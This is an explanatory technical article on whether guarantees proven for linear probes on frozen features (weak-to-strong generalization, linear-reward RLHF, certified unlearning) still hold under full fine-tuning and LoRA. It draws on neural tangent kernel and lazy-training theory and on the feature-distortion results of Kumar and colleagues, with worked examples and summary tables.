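# Do alignment guarantees proven for linear probes on frozen features survive full fine-tuning?

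## What frozen features, linear heads and lazy training are

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and how people can oversee systems whose work they cannot fully check. Some of this research proves guarantees, which are theorems that a method works if certain assumptions hold. A guarantee might be that a monitor keeps its accuracy, that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms the supervisor, or that a deletion procedure removes the influence of the deleted data.

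Proofs of this kind need a learner simple enough to analyse, and a common choice is a linear function on top of a neural network whose weights stay fixed. But after pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, developers usually post-train the model, which normally changes weights in every layer. Whether a theorem about the linear learner still applies to the post-trained network depends on which property of the linear learner the proof uses and how far the network has departed from that property.

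### A linear head on frozen features

Write a network with a single output as

f(x) = v·h(x).

Here x is the input, and h(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes from x just before its last layer. This list is the representation, and its entries are the features. The features depend on θ, the weights of all the earlier layers. The last layer, v, is the head. A classifier with several classes has one v per class, and the argument below applies to it unchanged.

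Features are frozen when training does not change θ. The trainer runs every example through the network once, stores the vectors h(x), and fits v to them. The result is a linear head. A linear head used to read information out of the model, such as whether the model is processing a false statement, is usually called a linear probe, and its h(x) may come from an inner layer. The head is linear in the features, but h can be as complicated a function of the raw input as the network allows.

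With N examples and a loss ℓ that compares an output z with a label y, the training objective is

L(v) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(v·h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

The two standard losses are the squared loss, ½(z − y)², and the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)) for labels of +1 and −1. Both are convex in z, meaning that their second derivatives are never negative. The second derivative is 1 for the squared loss and p(1 − p) for the logistic loss, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Since z is linear in v, the losses are also convex in v, so every local minimum of L is a global one. Adding a small penalty on the size of v makes the minimiser unique. It also stops v from growing without limit under the logistic loss when a linear function separates the data perfectly. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, contrast this with the loss of a deep network, which has many local minima, saddle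 points and plateaus. In the convex case, a proof can refer to "the trained head" without specifying the optimiser, the learning rate or the order of the examples.

Many proofs also use a separate property, the convexity of the set of functions. The average of two heads on the same features is another head on those features, so the functions v·h(x) form a convex class. A convex class does not imply that the loss is convex in the weights. For example, a model whose output is the product u·v of two trainable numbers can output any real number, so its class is convex. With a target of 1, however, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both fit perfectly, while their midpoint (0, 0) outputs 0, so the loss is not convex. Ordinary networks usually lack both properties. Their class is generally not convex because representing the average of two networks exactly generally requires a wider network.

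### The linearised model and its kernel

Now let all the weights be trainable. Call them w, and call their values at the start of training w₀. In fine-tuning, w₀ is the pretrained model. The linearised model replaces the network by its first-order Taylor expansion around that point:

f̄(w, x) = f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists the derivative of the output with respect to each weight. As Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) point out in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, this function is generally not linear in the input x. It is linear in the gradient, which serves as a second set of fixed features. The convexity argument therefore applies again, with w − w₀ in the place of v.

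The two linear models differ greatly in size. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and layers with a full rank of 12,288. A one-output head on a representation of that width has 12,288 parameters, while the linearised model has 175 billion.

A short calculation connects them. Suppose the trainer takes one small gradient step on an example x′. The weights move along ∇f(w₀, x′), so the output at some other input x changes in proportion to

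K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x)·∇f(w₀, x′).

This inner product is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. It measures how far learning on one input spills over to another. For f(x) = v·h(x), the derivative with respect to v is simply h(x). The derivative with respect to θ is J(x)ᵀv, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the earlier weights. Hence

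K(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′) + vᵀJ(x)J(x′)ᵀv.

The term h(x)·h(x′) is the kernel of a linear head on frozen features. The remaining term comes from the earlier layers, and freezing the features removes it. It is a sum of one contribution per layer, because an inner product over all the weights is a sum over groups of weights. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, prove this decomposition for a classifier with a bias term, which adds 1 to the last-layer part.

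The earlier layers' contribution grows with the square of the size of the head, v. At v = 0 that contribution is zero, so the first step of training the whole network is the same as the first step of training the head alone.

### Lazy training

Any smooth model stays close to its linearised version for the first few training steps. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach use the term "lazy training" only for the less expected case in which the two stay close until training stops. The gradient features and the NTK then hardly change, and the network behaves like a linear model throughout. In the opposite case, called feature learning or the rich regime, the representation changes substantially and the NTK changes with it.

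Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK of a fully connected network stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists demanding conditions for this result, including independent random initial weights, special scaling factors, an infinitesimal learning rate and unlimited training time. Fine-tuning violates the condition on the initial weights because it starts from a pretrained model. Researchers therefore compute the kernel at the pretrained weights, call it the empirical NTK, and check whether it changes during fine-tuning.

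Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, turn this check into two conditions. Changes in the output must match their first-order approximation, and the gradient at each input must stay close to its starting value. They call the second condition "Fixed Features", where "features" means the gradients ∇f, not h(x). The kernel also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice for language models, rescales each weight's update, and early in training it behaves roughly as if it used only the sign of each gradient entry. The corresponding kernel is ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)), which is not symmetric in its two inputs.

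The distinction between h and ∇f causes confusion. Lavie and colleagues describe the internal representations of a lazy network as essentially frozen. Yet Tomihari and Sato derive a formula for how much h(x) moves in the lazy regime, and the shift is generally nonzero. It is proportional to the head and to the remaining errors on the training examples. Jacot and colleagues had already remarked that each hidden unit moves less as the width grows, but that the units together move enough for the lower layers to learn.

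St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured this in very wide networks with two hidden layers, trained on text. At a width of 10,000, the last hidden layer moved by 4.9 in total length, and no single unit moved by more than about 0.10 on average. At 30,000, the figures were 10.6 and 0.14. The experiment supports the claim about the layer as a whole better than the claim about single units, whose movement should have shrunk with width but rose slightly. The total shift can still be a small fraction of h(x), whose length also grows with width. But the shift changes the output by its product with the head, and that product need not be small.

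### A criterion for laziness

Chizat and colleagues give a test that needs only quantities at the start of training. Take one gradient step of size η on the loss L. The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L. Over the same step the gradient features change by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖·‖∇²f‖/‖∇f‖, where ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, the curvature of the model in its weights. Training is lazy if the loss drops a great deal before the gradient features have had time to move, which is to say if the former fraction is much larger than the latter. For the squared loss this reduces to

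κ = |f(w₀) − y| · ‖∇²f(w₀)‖ / ‖∇f(w₀)‖² ≪ 1,

or the distance to the target times the curvature, divided by the squared gradient norm. The condition is sufficient and not necessary: training can be lazy even when κ is large.

We can compute κ by hand for the product model f = u·v. If training starts at u = v = s with target s² + 1, the initial distance to the target is 1 for every s. The gradient is (v, u) = (s, s), with squared norm 2s². The second-derivative matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so its norm is 1. Therefore κ = 1/(2s²). Because the weights start equal, they receive equal updates and stay equal, so training ends at u = v = √(s² + 1).

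| Start (u = v) | Target | κ | Weights after training | Change in each weight | Kernel u² + v² | True output at the linearised solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 0.005 | 10.05 | 0.5% | 200 → 202 | 101.0025 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 41% | 2 → 4 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.5 | 14.14 | 41% | 200 → 400 | 225 |

The last column shows how far the real model misses the target when given the weights that solve the linearised problem. For s = 10 and a target of 101, it misses by a quarter of a percent of the distance that training had to cover. For s = 1, it misses by a quarter of that distance. The bottom row starts from the same model as the top row but has a more distant target, and training is no longer lazy. Whether training is lazy therefore depends on both the model and the task. A pretrained network may train lazily on a task it can nearly do already but not on one that is new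 to it.

The example also shows that lazy training does not freeze the features. If u is the feature and v is the head, the feature in the top row moves by only 0.5%, from 10 to 10.05. But the old head of 10 applied to the new feature gives 100.5, which is halfway from 100 to 101, so half of the learning came from the change in the feature. The kernel splits the same way, with 100 from the head's gradient and 100 from the feature's. If the trainer had frozen u, the head alone would have moved to 10.1.

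In this analysis, laziness comes more from the scale of a model's output than from the model's width. Multiplying the output by a constant α while keeping the starting output bounded makes κ fall as 1/α. For the squared loss, Chizat and colleagues bound the gap between the real and linearised outputs by a quantity of the same form as κ, multiplied by the square of the number of steps. The bound therefore loosens as training gets longer, even when κ is small, although they remove this dependence on time for models that have enough parameters to fit every target and a large enough α.

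Linearised training makes networks less accurate, at least when they start from random weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues trained a wide VGG-11 network to 89.7% test accuracy in the ordinary way and 61.7% in the linearised regime. In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernel of image networks through ordinary training. The kernel changed fast at first and then kept changing within a narrower range, and networks generally ended up more accurate the later they switched to linearised training. Starting from pretrained weights is different because the network can be much closer to the target. Malladi and colleagues found lazy behaviour on some language tasks with few examples but not on others.

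### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and can change all of them, using the real network rather than its Taylor expansion. The features h(x) can therefore change, the loss is generally not convex in the weights, and the functions that training can reach need not form a convex class. How the features change, and whether the change damages what the network learned in pretraining, depend on the task and the method.

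Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, to avoid storing a separate copy of GPT-3's 175 billion weights for every task. For each chosen weight matrix W₀, the layer computes W₀x + BAx, and training updates only B and A. B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension r is the rank of the update. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the pretrained model. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

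LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ but not the features. The layer's effective matrix is W₀ + BA, so once B is nonzero, the layer's outputs change, and so do the inputs to every later layer. LoRA therefore breaks a theorem's assumption of a fixed h(x), as full fine-tuning does.

LoRA also loses convexity, and linearising the model does not restore it. The linearised model is linear in the update BA, but BA is a product of two unknowns, like u·v. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, prove a weaker property than convexity. With LoRA rank r, K outputs and N training examples, if r(r + 1)/2 exceeds KN, then a slightly perturbed version of the loss has no local minimum worse than the global one. For one output, the rank must be at least 14 with 100 examples and at least 141 with 10,000. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) describes such rank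 conditions as sufficient, in the lazy regime, for LoRA to recover solutions comparable to those of full fine-tuning.

Malladi and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. At the start of training, the gradient with respect to B is a random projection of the gradient with respect to the full matrix, and random projections of high enough dimension roughly preserve inner products. LoRA with a sufficiently large rank therefore has nearly the same NTK as full fine-tuning. The result is informative only where full fine-tuning is itself lazy. Jang and colleagues also object that it treats A as fixed during training and needs a rank of order 1/ε² to reach an accuracy of ε.

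### The two usual training objectives

Head training, LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in which weights can change, and the training objective is a separate choice. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives prompts with example answers, and training raises the log-probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. This is a cross-entropy loss, the many-class version of the logistic loss, and with frozen features it is convex in the head. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them by comparing a final number with the answer key or by running code against tests, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The RLVR objective is not convex in the head, even with frozen features. If a prompt has one right and one wrong answer, and the model picks the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),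 where z = v·h(x), then the expected reward is p, an S-shaped function of z that is neither convex nor concave. The model's answers also change as the head changes, so the network computes the same function h on different text. Extending a theorem about SFT with a linear head to RLVR on a whole network therefore takes two separate steps, one from SFT to RLVR and one from the head to all the weights.

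### Three senses in which a guarantee can survive

A guarantee may survive because its premises still hold approximately. If κ is small and the run is short, the network stays near its linearised model, and a theorem about linear models can carry over with an added error term. This works for proofs that can use the gradients ∇f as features. Lazy training helps much less when a proof requires h(x) itself to stay fixed, as the product model with s = 10 shows.

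In other cases the premises fail, but a different argument still yields a weaker bound. The result of Jang and colleagues on LoRA is an example. The loss is not convex in A and B, so the convex theorem does not apply, but they prove that above a certain rank, bad local minima do not trap the optimiser. Their proof adds this condition on the rank, slightly alters the loss, and still assumes that the network is lazy.

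Finally, experiments may show the predicted behaviour without any proof that it must occur. Malladi and colleagues found that regression with the empirical NTK came close to the accuracy of real fine-tuning on 12 of 14 language tasks, but only 8 of those 12 consistently met their conditions for kernel behaviour. On the other four, the linear theory gave roughly the right accuracy even though its premises did not reliably hold. This evidence covers one model and at most a few hundred training examples, and it doesn't limit how large the error could be elsewhere.

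## How often alignment theorems assume fixed features or convexity

The assumption is easiest to count in the theory of weak-to-strong generalization, where *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) has already sorted much of the literature. The topic goes back to Burns and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, at about GPT-2's level. GPT-4 became more accurate than the model that supervised it, and theorists have tried to explain how this can happen.

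### Eleven weak-to-strong papers

Awano and Suzuki sort ten earlier papers and their own into three groups. Four papers offer abstract frameworks, four study linear or random-feature models, and three analyse training in which the student's features change. A random-feature model fixes its first-layer weights at random values and trains only the output layer.

Four of the papers are "abstract", meaning that they do not analyse gradient-based training. Two of these fix the representation and two do not. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives the strong model a fixed representation and lets it choose from a convex set of functions on top. The proof needs the convexity, and freezing the representation is the easy way to get it. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) fits a linear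 head to a fixed representation h. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) prove bounds for any classifier that gives similar inputs the same label, regardless of how it was trained.

The linear group is more uniform. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, train linear classifiers that fit every weak label exactly. Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, run two linear regressions, the first of which supplies labels for the second. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, also use linear regression, but let the teacher and student have different feature subspaces. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study random-feature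 networks.

Of the eleven papers, six fix the student's representation, three train it, and two leave it open. The three in the feature-learning group are by Awano and Suzuki, Moniri and Hassani (2025), and Oh, Song and Yun (*From Linear to Nonlinear*, 2025).

Awano and Suzuki's list is incomplete. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, again put a fine-tuning function on top of a given representation. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds bounds for classification and regression, and *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) continues the work on random features. The list is also not a random sample, because Awano and Suzuki drew it up to show a gap that their own theorem fills.

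### Preference learning and unlearning

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, assume that the reward for answer a to prompt x is

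r(x, a) = θ·φ(x, a),

where φ is a fixed feature map and θ is a list of unknown coefficients. They call this assumption widely used and cite Zhu and colleagues (2023) and Xiong and colleagues (2023) for it. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, name three more papers, from 2020 to 2023, in which the reward of a whole sequence of actions is linear in given features.

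Certified unlearning requires that, after deletion, the model is statistically hard to tell apart from one that never saw the deleted data. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 works on unlearning and on making data hard to learn from. Of the 132 unlearning papers it sorts by type, 98 offer no formal certificate, 14 certify deletion for convex losses, 11 certify it for non-convex losses, and 9 retrain on the remaining data.

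The table below combines the eleven weak-to-strong papers, Li and colleagues with the two papers they cite, the two certified groups from the review, and Wang and colleagues as a contrast. It can't be used to estimate a percentage for the field because of how the papers were selected. The preference-learning rows come from one paper's citations, and Wang and colleagues are included because their work lacks the assumption. Zhang and colleagues favoured methods that scale to deep networks and covered the convex ones only "for completeness", so their ratio of 14 to 11 may well understate the convex share.

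| Paper | What it guarantees | What training changes | Assumption the proof uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charikar and colleagues | Student beats teacher by at least the misfit | Function on top of h | Fixed h, convex class, near-realizability |
| Xue and colleagues | Size of the student's shortfall due to weak labels | Linear head | Fixed h whose main components are well estimated from the data |
| Lang and colleagues | Student corrects teacher's errors | Any part of the classifier | Expansion and robustness |
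| Shin and colleagues | Lower error on inputs too hard for the teacher | Any part of the classifier | Expansion and robustness; inputs split into easy and hard parts |
| Wu and Sahai | When the student goes from guessing to near-perfect accuracy | Linear classifier | Fixed Gaussian features |
| Ildiz and colleagues | Student's error, almost exactly | Linear regression | Fixed Gaussian features |
| Dong and colleagues | Variance of the student's error | Linear regression | Fixed features in low-dimensional subspaces |
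| Medvedev and colleagues | Weak-to-strong gains in random-feature networks | Output layer | Random features, never trained |
| Moniri and Hassani | How gains arise after one gradient step | Small nonlinear model | One feature direction known exactly at the start |
| Oh and colleagues | Gains through feature learning | Two-layer convolutional network | Linear convolutional teacher, no pretraining |
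| Awano and Suzuki | Student finds the target feature and keeps others | First layer of a two-layer network | Gaussian inputs, known task subspaces |
| Zhu and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues | Accuracy of the learned reward coefficients | Reward coefficients | Reward linear in fixed features |
| Li and colleagues | Gap to the best policy shrinks roughly as 1/√n | Policy coefficients | Reward linear in fixed features |
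| 14 papers in Zhang and colleagues | Certified deletion | Weights of a convex model | Convex loss |
| 11 papers in Zhang and colleagues | Certified deletion | Weights of a deep network | Added noise; often a smooth loss or positive-definite Hessian |
| Wang and colleagues | Near-optimal policy from a limited number of comparisons | Any reward function in a known class | Realizability, known link function, low eluder dimension |

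### How authors defend the assumption

Xue and colleagues give three reasons for studying linear functions on a fixed representation. One is that people do train linear heads on frozen models, both to build classifiers from text embeddings and to probe activations. Charikar and colleagues similarly argue that tuning only the last linear layer is a popular way to fine-tune. Both are right that the practice is common, but this only shows where the theorem applies directly, and gives no reason to expect the result to hold when a developer trains the other layers too.

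Whether a reward model's features are fixed depends on the training stage. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, which adds a linear layer after the last transformer block of the SFT model and fits the reward model's parameters to human comparisons. The reward is linear in the last-layer features, but training can change those features along with the linear layer, so φ is not fixed. The reward model does stay fixed during the later reinforcement-learning stage, so a theorem about that stage alone can accurately treat its features as constant.

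The second reason is that fine-tuning large language models, in the words of Xue and colleagues, "largely operates in the NTK regime". Dong and colleagues write that their analysis of linear probing "naturally extends" to fine-tuning in general because fine-tuning is approximately in that regime. Wu and Sahai are more careful. They say that the linear approximation holds if the weights stay close to where they started, but leave open whether the weights do. Malladi and colleagues, whom Xue and Dong both cite on this point, found kernel behaviour on only some of their tasks, so "largely" is stronger than their experiments justify.

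Even where the NTK claim is true, the theorem applies to the gradient ∇f at the pretrained weights, which Dong and colleagues use in place of the representation. Every condition they placed on the features must now hold for the gradients. The gradients have to lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and some linear function of them has to fit the task with an error well below the noise in the labels. To support the assumption of low dimension, they cite earlier measurements showing that fine-tuning needs few directions. They also accept that a network in the kernel regime learns few new features, so the pretrained ones must already suit the task.

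The third reason is empirical. Xue and colleagues use their theorem to derive a measure of overlap between the two models' representations, which they can compute without labels for the fine-tuning task. They tested it on 150 small transformers and 52 large language models, across eight datasets, and report that it tracked weak-to-strong performance. They also report that their insights carried over to fine-tuning entire language models. This is better evidence for full fine-tuning than the popularity of linear heads, but the measure could rank models correctly even if the theorem's formula for the error were wrong.

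Authors on both sides also cite the same experiments by Burns and colleagues. Shin and colleagues used linear probes in their language-model experiments because Burns and colleagues had found that probing results often align with those of full fine-tuning. Awano and Suzuki cite the finding that full fine-tuning does better than probing. These readings are compatible if the two methods show similar trends at different levels of accuracy, but then a bound on the accuracy of one method need not hold for the other.

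Researchers make other assumptions to make the mathematics possible, and mostly admit it. Wu and Sahai assume Gaussian features "for the sake of theoretical tractability" and give the feature covariance only two distinct eigenvalues to simplify the analysis. Dong and colleagues assume in their main text that the features lie exactly in a low-dimensional subspace, but note that real features lie only close to one. Li and colleagues justify the linear reward mainly by precedent. They criticise earlier RLHF theory for treating policy optimisation as exact and for requiring data that cover every feature direction, but they keep its fixed feature map.

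Wu and Sahai assume Gaussian features to make their proof tractable, not to describe what developers do, so showing that real features are not Gaussian would not refute their theorem. It still proves that, in at least one setting, a student can fit every weak label and still generalise well. Convexity in unlearning is the clearest case of an assumption made for tractability, because Zhang and colleagues say outright that it does not hold for modern deep networks. The NTK claim is different because it describes how fine-tuning behaves, and researchers can check it on a particular model and task.

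### Theorems that do without it

Lang and colleagues replace assumptions about the student's features with assumptions about the data and the trained student. Suppose the teacher mislabels a fraction α of the inputs in some class. Each input has a set of neighbours, for example the fluent paraphrases of a text. The student is robust at an input if it gives the neighbours the same label. The data satisfy expansion with constant c if, whenever a large enough set contains a fraction p of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours include more than a fraction cp of the mislabelled inputs. The theorem requires expansion only for sets that the student's function class can generate.

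The argument is then fairly intuitive. If the student agrees with the teacher on a correctly labelled review and is robust there, it also gives the right label to a paraphrase that the teacher got wrong. When the student also fits the teacher's labels well enough, the bound is

true error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 3c/2) + [2α/(1 − 2α)] × (share of non-robust inputs).

The theorem doesn't require a fixed h, a convex class or a convex loss, so the student could come from full fine-tuning. But it doesn't show that fine-tuning produces a robust student. A student that copies all the teacher's labels has a true error of exactly α, and under expansion it must be non-robust on many inputs to do so. A more flexible student also makes expansion harder to satisfy, because its function class generates more sets, and harder to verify from a finite sample.

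Lang and colleagues tested the bound on film reviews, using as the teacher a crude rule that compared how often "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. On negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time. A tighter version of the bound limited the students' error to 5%, and the worst of five students had an error of 4%. On positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time, the bound was 37%, and the worst student had an error of 35%, so that student did not improve on the rule. It is encouraging that the bound held in both cases, but the students were linear classifiers on frozen text embeddings. Shin and colleagues also used linear probes in their language-model experiments. Neither theorem requires frozen features, but these tests provide little evidence about what happens without them.

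Xue and colleagues object that this approach explains how the student corrects errors only by underfitting, where the student fails to reproduce the teacher's mistakes on the training data. Wu and Sahai prove that a student can reproduce all of those mistakes and still do well on new inputs, but their proof is for a linear model on Gaussian features.

The feature-learning papers let the representation change but simplify the network. Awano and Suzuki use a two-layer network in which pretraining has already divided the neurons into one group per task. The student is also given a low-dimensional subspace that contains the feature it must find. This setup is far from a transformer, but the student still has to learn the feature direction.

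In preference learning, Wang and colleagues allow any known class of reward functions that contains the true one. The number of human comparisons they need grows with the square of the class's eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make before it identifies the right function. For a linear reward with d features, this dimension is about d, up to logarithmic factors. It can be much larger for a richer class, and the guarantee is useful only if it stays manageable. The guarantee also requires a known link function, which turns a difference in reward into the probability that a person prefers one answer. They show that if the link function is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine even with two candidate link functions.

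Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far, and asks a person only when two of these functions disagree enough about a new case. The theorem assumes the algorithm can find the pair that disagrees most, but this search is a non-convex problem when the reward functions are neural networks.

Certified unlearning methods for deep networks avoid assuming convexity mainly by adding noise during further fine-tuning, which makes the edited model harder to distinguish from a retrained one. Zhang and colleagues note that many of these methods still assume smooth losses or positive-definite Hessians, and that modern activation functions and losses may violate these assumptions. More recent methods relax them.

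## How full fine-tuning changes pretrained features

Six of the eleven weak-to-strong papers fix the student's features, so how far their results apply to ordinary fine-tuning depends on how the features change when every weight is trained. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this for a two-layer linear network in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They found that training changes the features of some inputs and not others, so a single head cannot suit both.

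### Why the head and the features stop matching

Their network is f(x) = v·Bx. The matrix B turns an input of d numbers into k features, and v is the head. B starts at its pretrained value B₀, and v starts at zero or at random values.

For the squared loss, the gradient with respect to the feature matrix B is a sum over the training examples, and each term is a multiple of v xᵢᵀ, where v is the head. If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input, then xᵢᵀu = 0 in every term, so training never changes the features Bu. But the head multiplies the features of every input, so after training has fitted it to the changed features, it also multiplies the unchanged ones.

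A simple example has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with pretrained weights b = (1, 1), and a linear probe that multiplies this feature by a weight v. The true function is x₁ + x₂, and every training input lies along the first coordinate. If the feature is frozen, training moves v to 1, and the model is correct on all inputs.

Now let all the weights train, starting from v = 0. With very small steps (gradient flow), and with e = 1 − v·b₁ as the remaining error, the weights follow

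dv/dt = e·b₁ and db₁/dt = e·v.

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ gives the same right-hand side. This means v² and b₁² grow at the same rate, so b₁² − v² stays at 1. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1. These two conditions give v = 0.786 and b₁ = 1.272. Since b₂ is still 1, the model predicts 0.786 instead of 1 on the second coordinate.

Stopping early makes this worse, because v rises steadily towards 0.786. If v reached 1, b₁ would be √2 and the model would predict 1.414 on the first coordinate, so no point on the path predicts both coordinates correctly.

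The size of the mistake depends on the starting scales. In every row below, the true function is x₁ + x₂ and the correct prediction is 1.

| Features at start | Head at start | b₁ after training | Head after training | Prediction on second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), frozen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.272 | 0.786 | 0.786 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.201 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 10.0005 | 0.100 | 0.99995 |
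| (0.1, 0.1) | 0 | 1.003 | 0.998 | 0.100 |

With large features, a small change in the head is enough, and the frozen-feature answer is almost exact. With small features, most of the learning has to happen in b₁, and almost none of it reaches the second coordinate. The laziness criterion κ is 0.01 for features of size 10, 1 for size 1, and 100 for size 0.1.

But lazy training alone doesn't prevent the mismatch. For example, if the features are (10, 10), the head is 10 and the true function is 101(x₁ + x₂), training is lazy, as in the product model u·v, and the first feature weight and the head both move to 10.05. On the second coordinate the model then predicts 100.5, only halfway from 100 to 101. The mismatch here depends on how large the features are relative to the head.

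### The general theorem

Kumar and colleagues assume that the true function is linear in some ideal features B\*, with ideal head v\*, and that the pretrained features are good, meaning that B₀ is within a distance ε of B\* after a suitable rotation. Both matrices have orthonormal rows, which fixes the scale that the table varies. They also assume a large distribution shift. The training inputs span fewer than d − k dimensions, while the test inputs cover all d. Then, at every moment of fine-tuning,

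√(test error) ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here σ is the smallest mean squared size of the test inputs in any direction, and w\* is the vector of the true function's weights on the raw inputs. θ is the largest angle between the space of pretrained features and the space the training inputs don't cover, so cos θ is zero if some feature lies entirely within the training directions. φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²| measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal head v\*.

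The proof follows the example. The features keep their pretrained values outside the training directions, so low error there requires a head close to v\*. The matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant during training, as b₁² − v² did in the example. If the head has moved far from its initial value, the features along the training directions must therefore have changed too, which causes errors in those directions.

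Kumar and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions on the angles, the test error of a linear head becomes negligible relative to that of fine-tuning as ε goes to zero. But fine-tuning has the lower error on new examples from the training distribution. If the pretrained features are imperfect, no linear head on them fits the training data exactly, but fine-tuning can adjust the features until one does.

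The bound weakens as ε grows because errors in the pretrained features can cancel errors from fine-tuning. For example, with pretrained features of (1, 1.2), a linear head predicts 1.2 on the second coordinate, while full fine-tuning predicts 0.943, which is closer to the true value.

The theorem also assumes that the starting head is far from the ideal one. This assumption fits a classifier or reward model, where developers attach a new head to a pretrained network. SFT and RLVR usually keep the language model's own output layer, so φ could be much smaller and the bound may be close to zero or negative. The features can still change then, but the theorem does not show that the change is harmful.

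### The image experiments

In 2022 Kumar and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on image classifiers, using six training datasets and ten test sets from other distributions. For example, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Averaged across the datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate than linear probing in distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate out of distribution (59.3% against 66.2%).

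The linear head was more accurate than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, were built to replicate the original data closely, so they do not meet the theorem's assumption of a large shift. The gap was largest on the sketch dataset, where the linear head scored 79.7% and fine-tuning 55.5%. Without that dataset, the average difference falls from 6.9 points to 5.0. The result also depended on the quality of the features, since with a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning beat the linear head on unfamiliar animal subtypes by 71% to 66%.

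As the theorem predicts, early stopping did not close the gap. Even when the researchers used the shifted test data to pick the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear head.

The evidence for the mechanism is weaker. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar inputs by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted inputs by 0.0167. The shifted inputs' features moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far as the others. In the linear theorem, features outside the training directions do not move at all. A frozen-feature guarantee therefore can't rely on the features of unfamiliar inputs staying fixed in a deep network.

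### Training the head first

The theorem suggests fitting a linear head on frozen features before fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, fine-tuning would then start from v = 1 and b = (1, 1). The training error is already zero there, so v and b don't change and the second coordinate stays right. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pretrained features are perfect. They could not prove an upper bound on the error when the features are imperfect, which is the case that matters in practice.

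Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model gave the best average accuracy both in distribution (85.7%) and out of distribution (68.9%). On the animal images, this method moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

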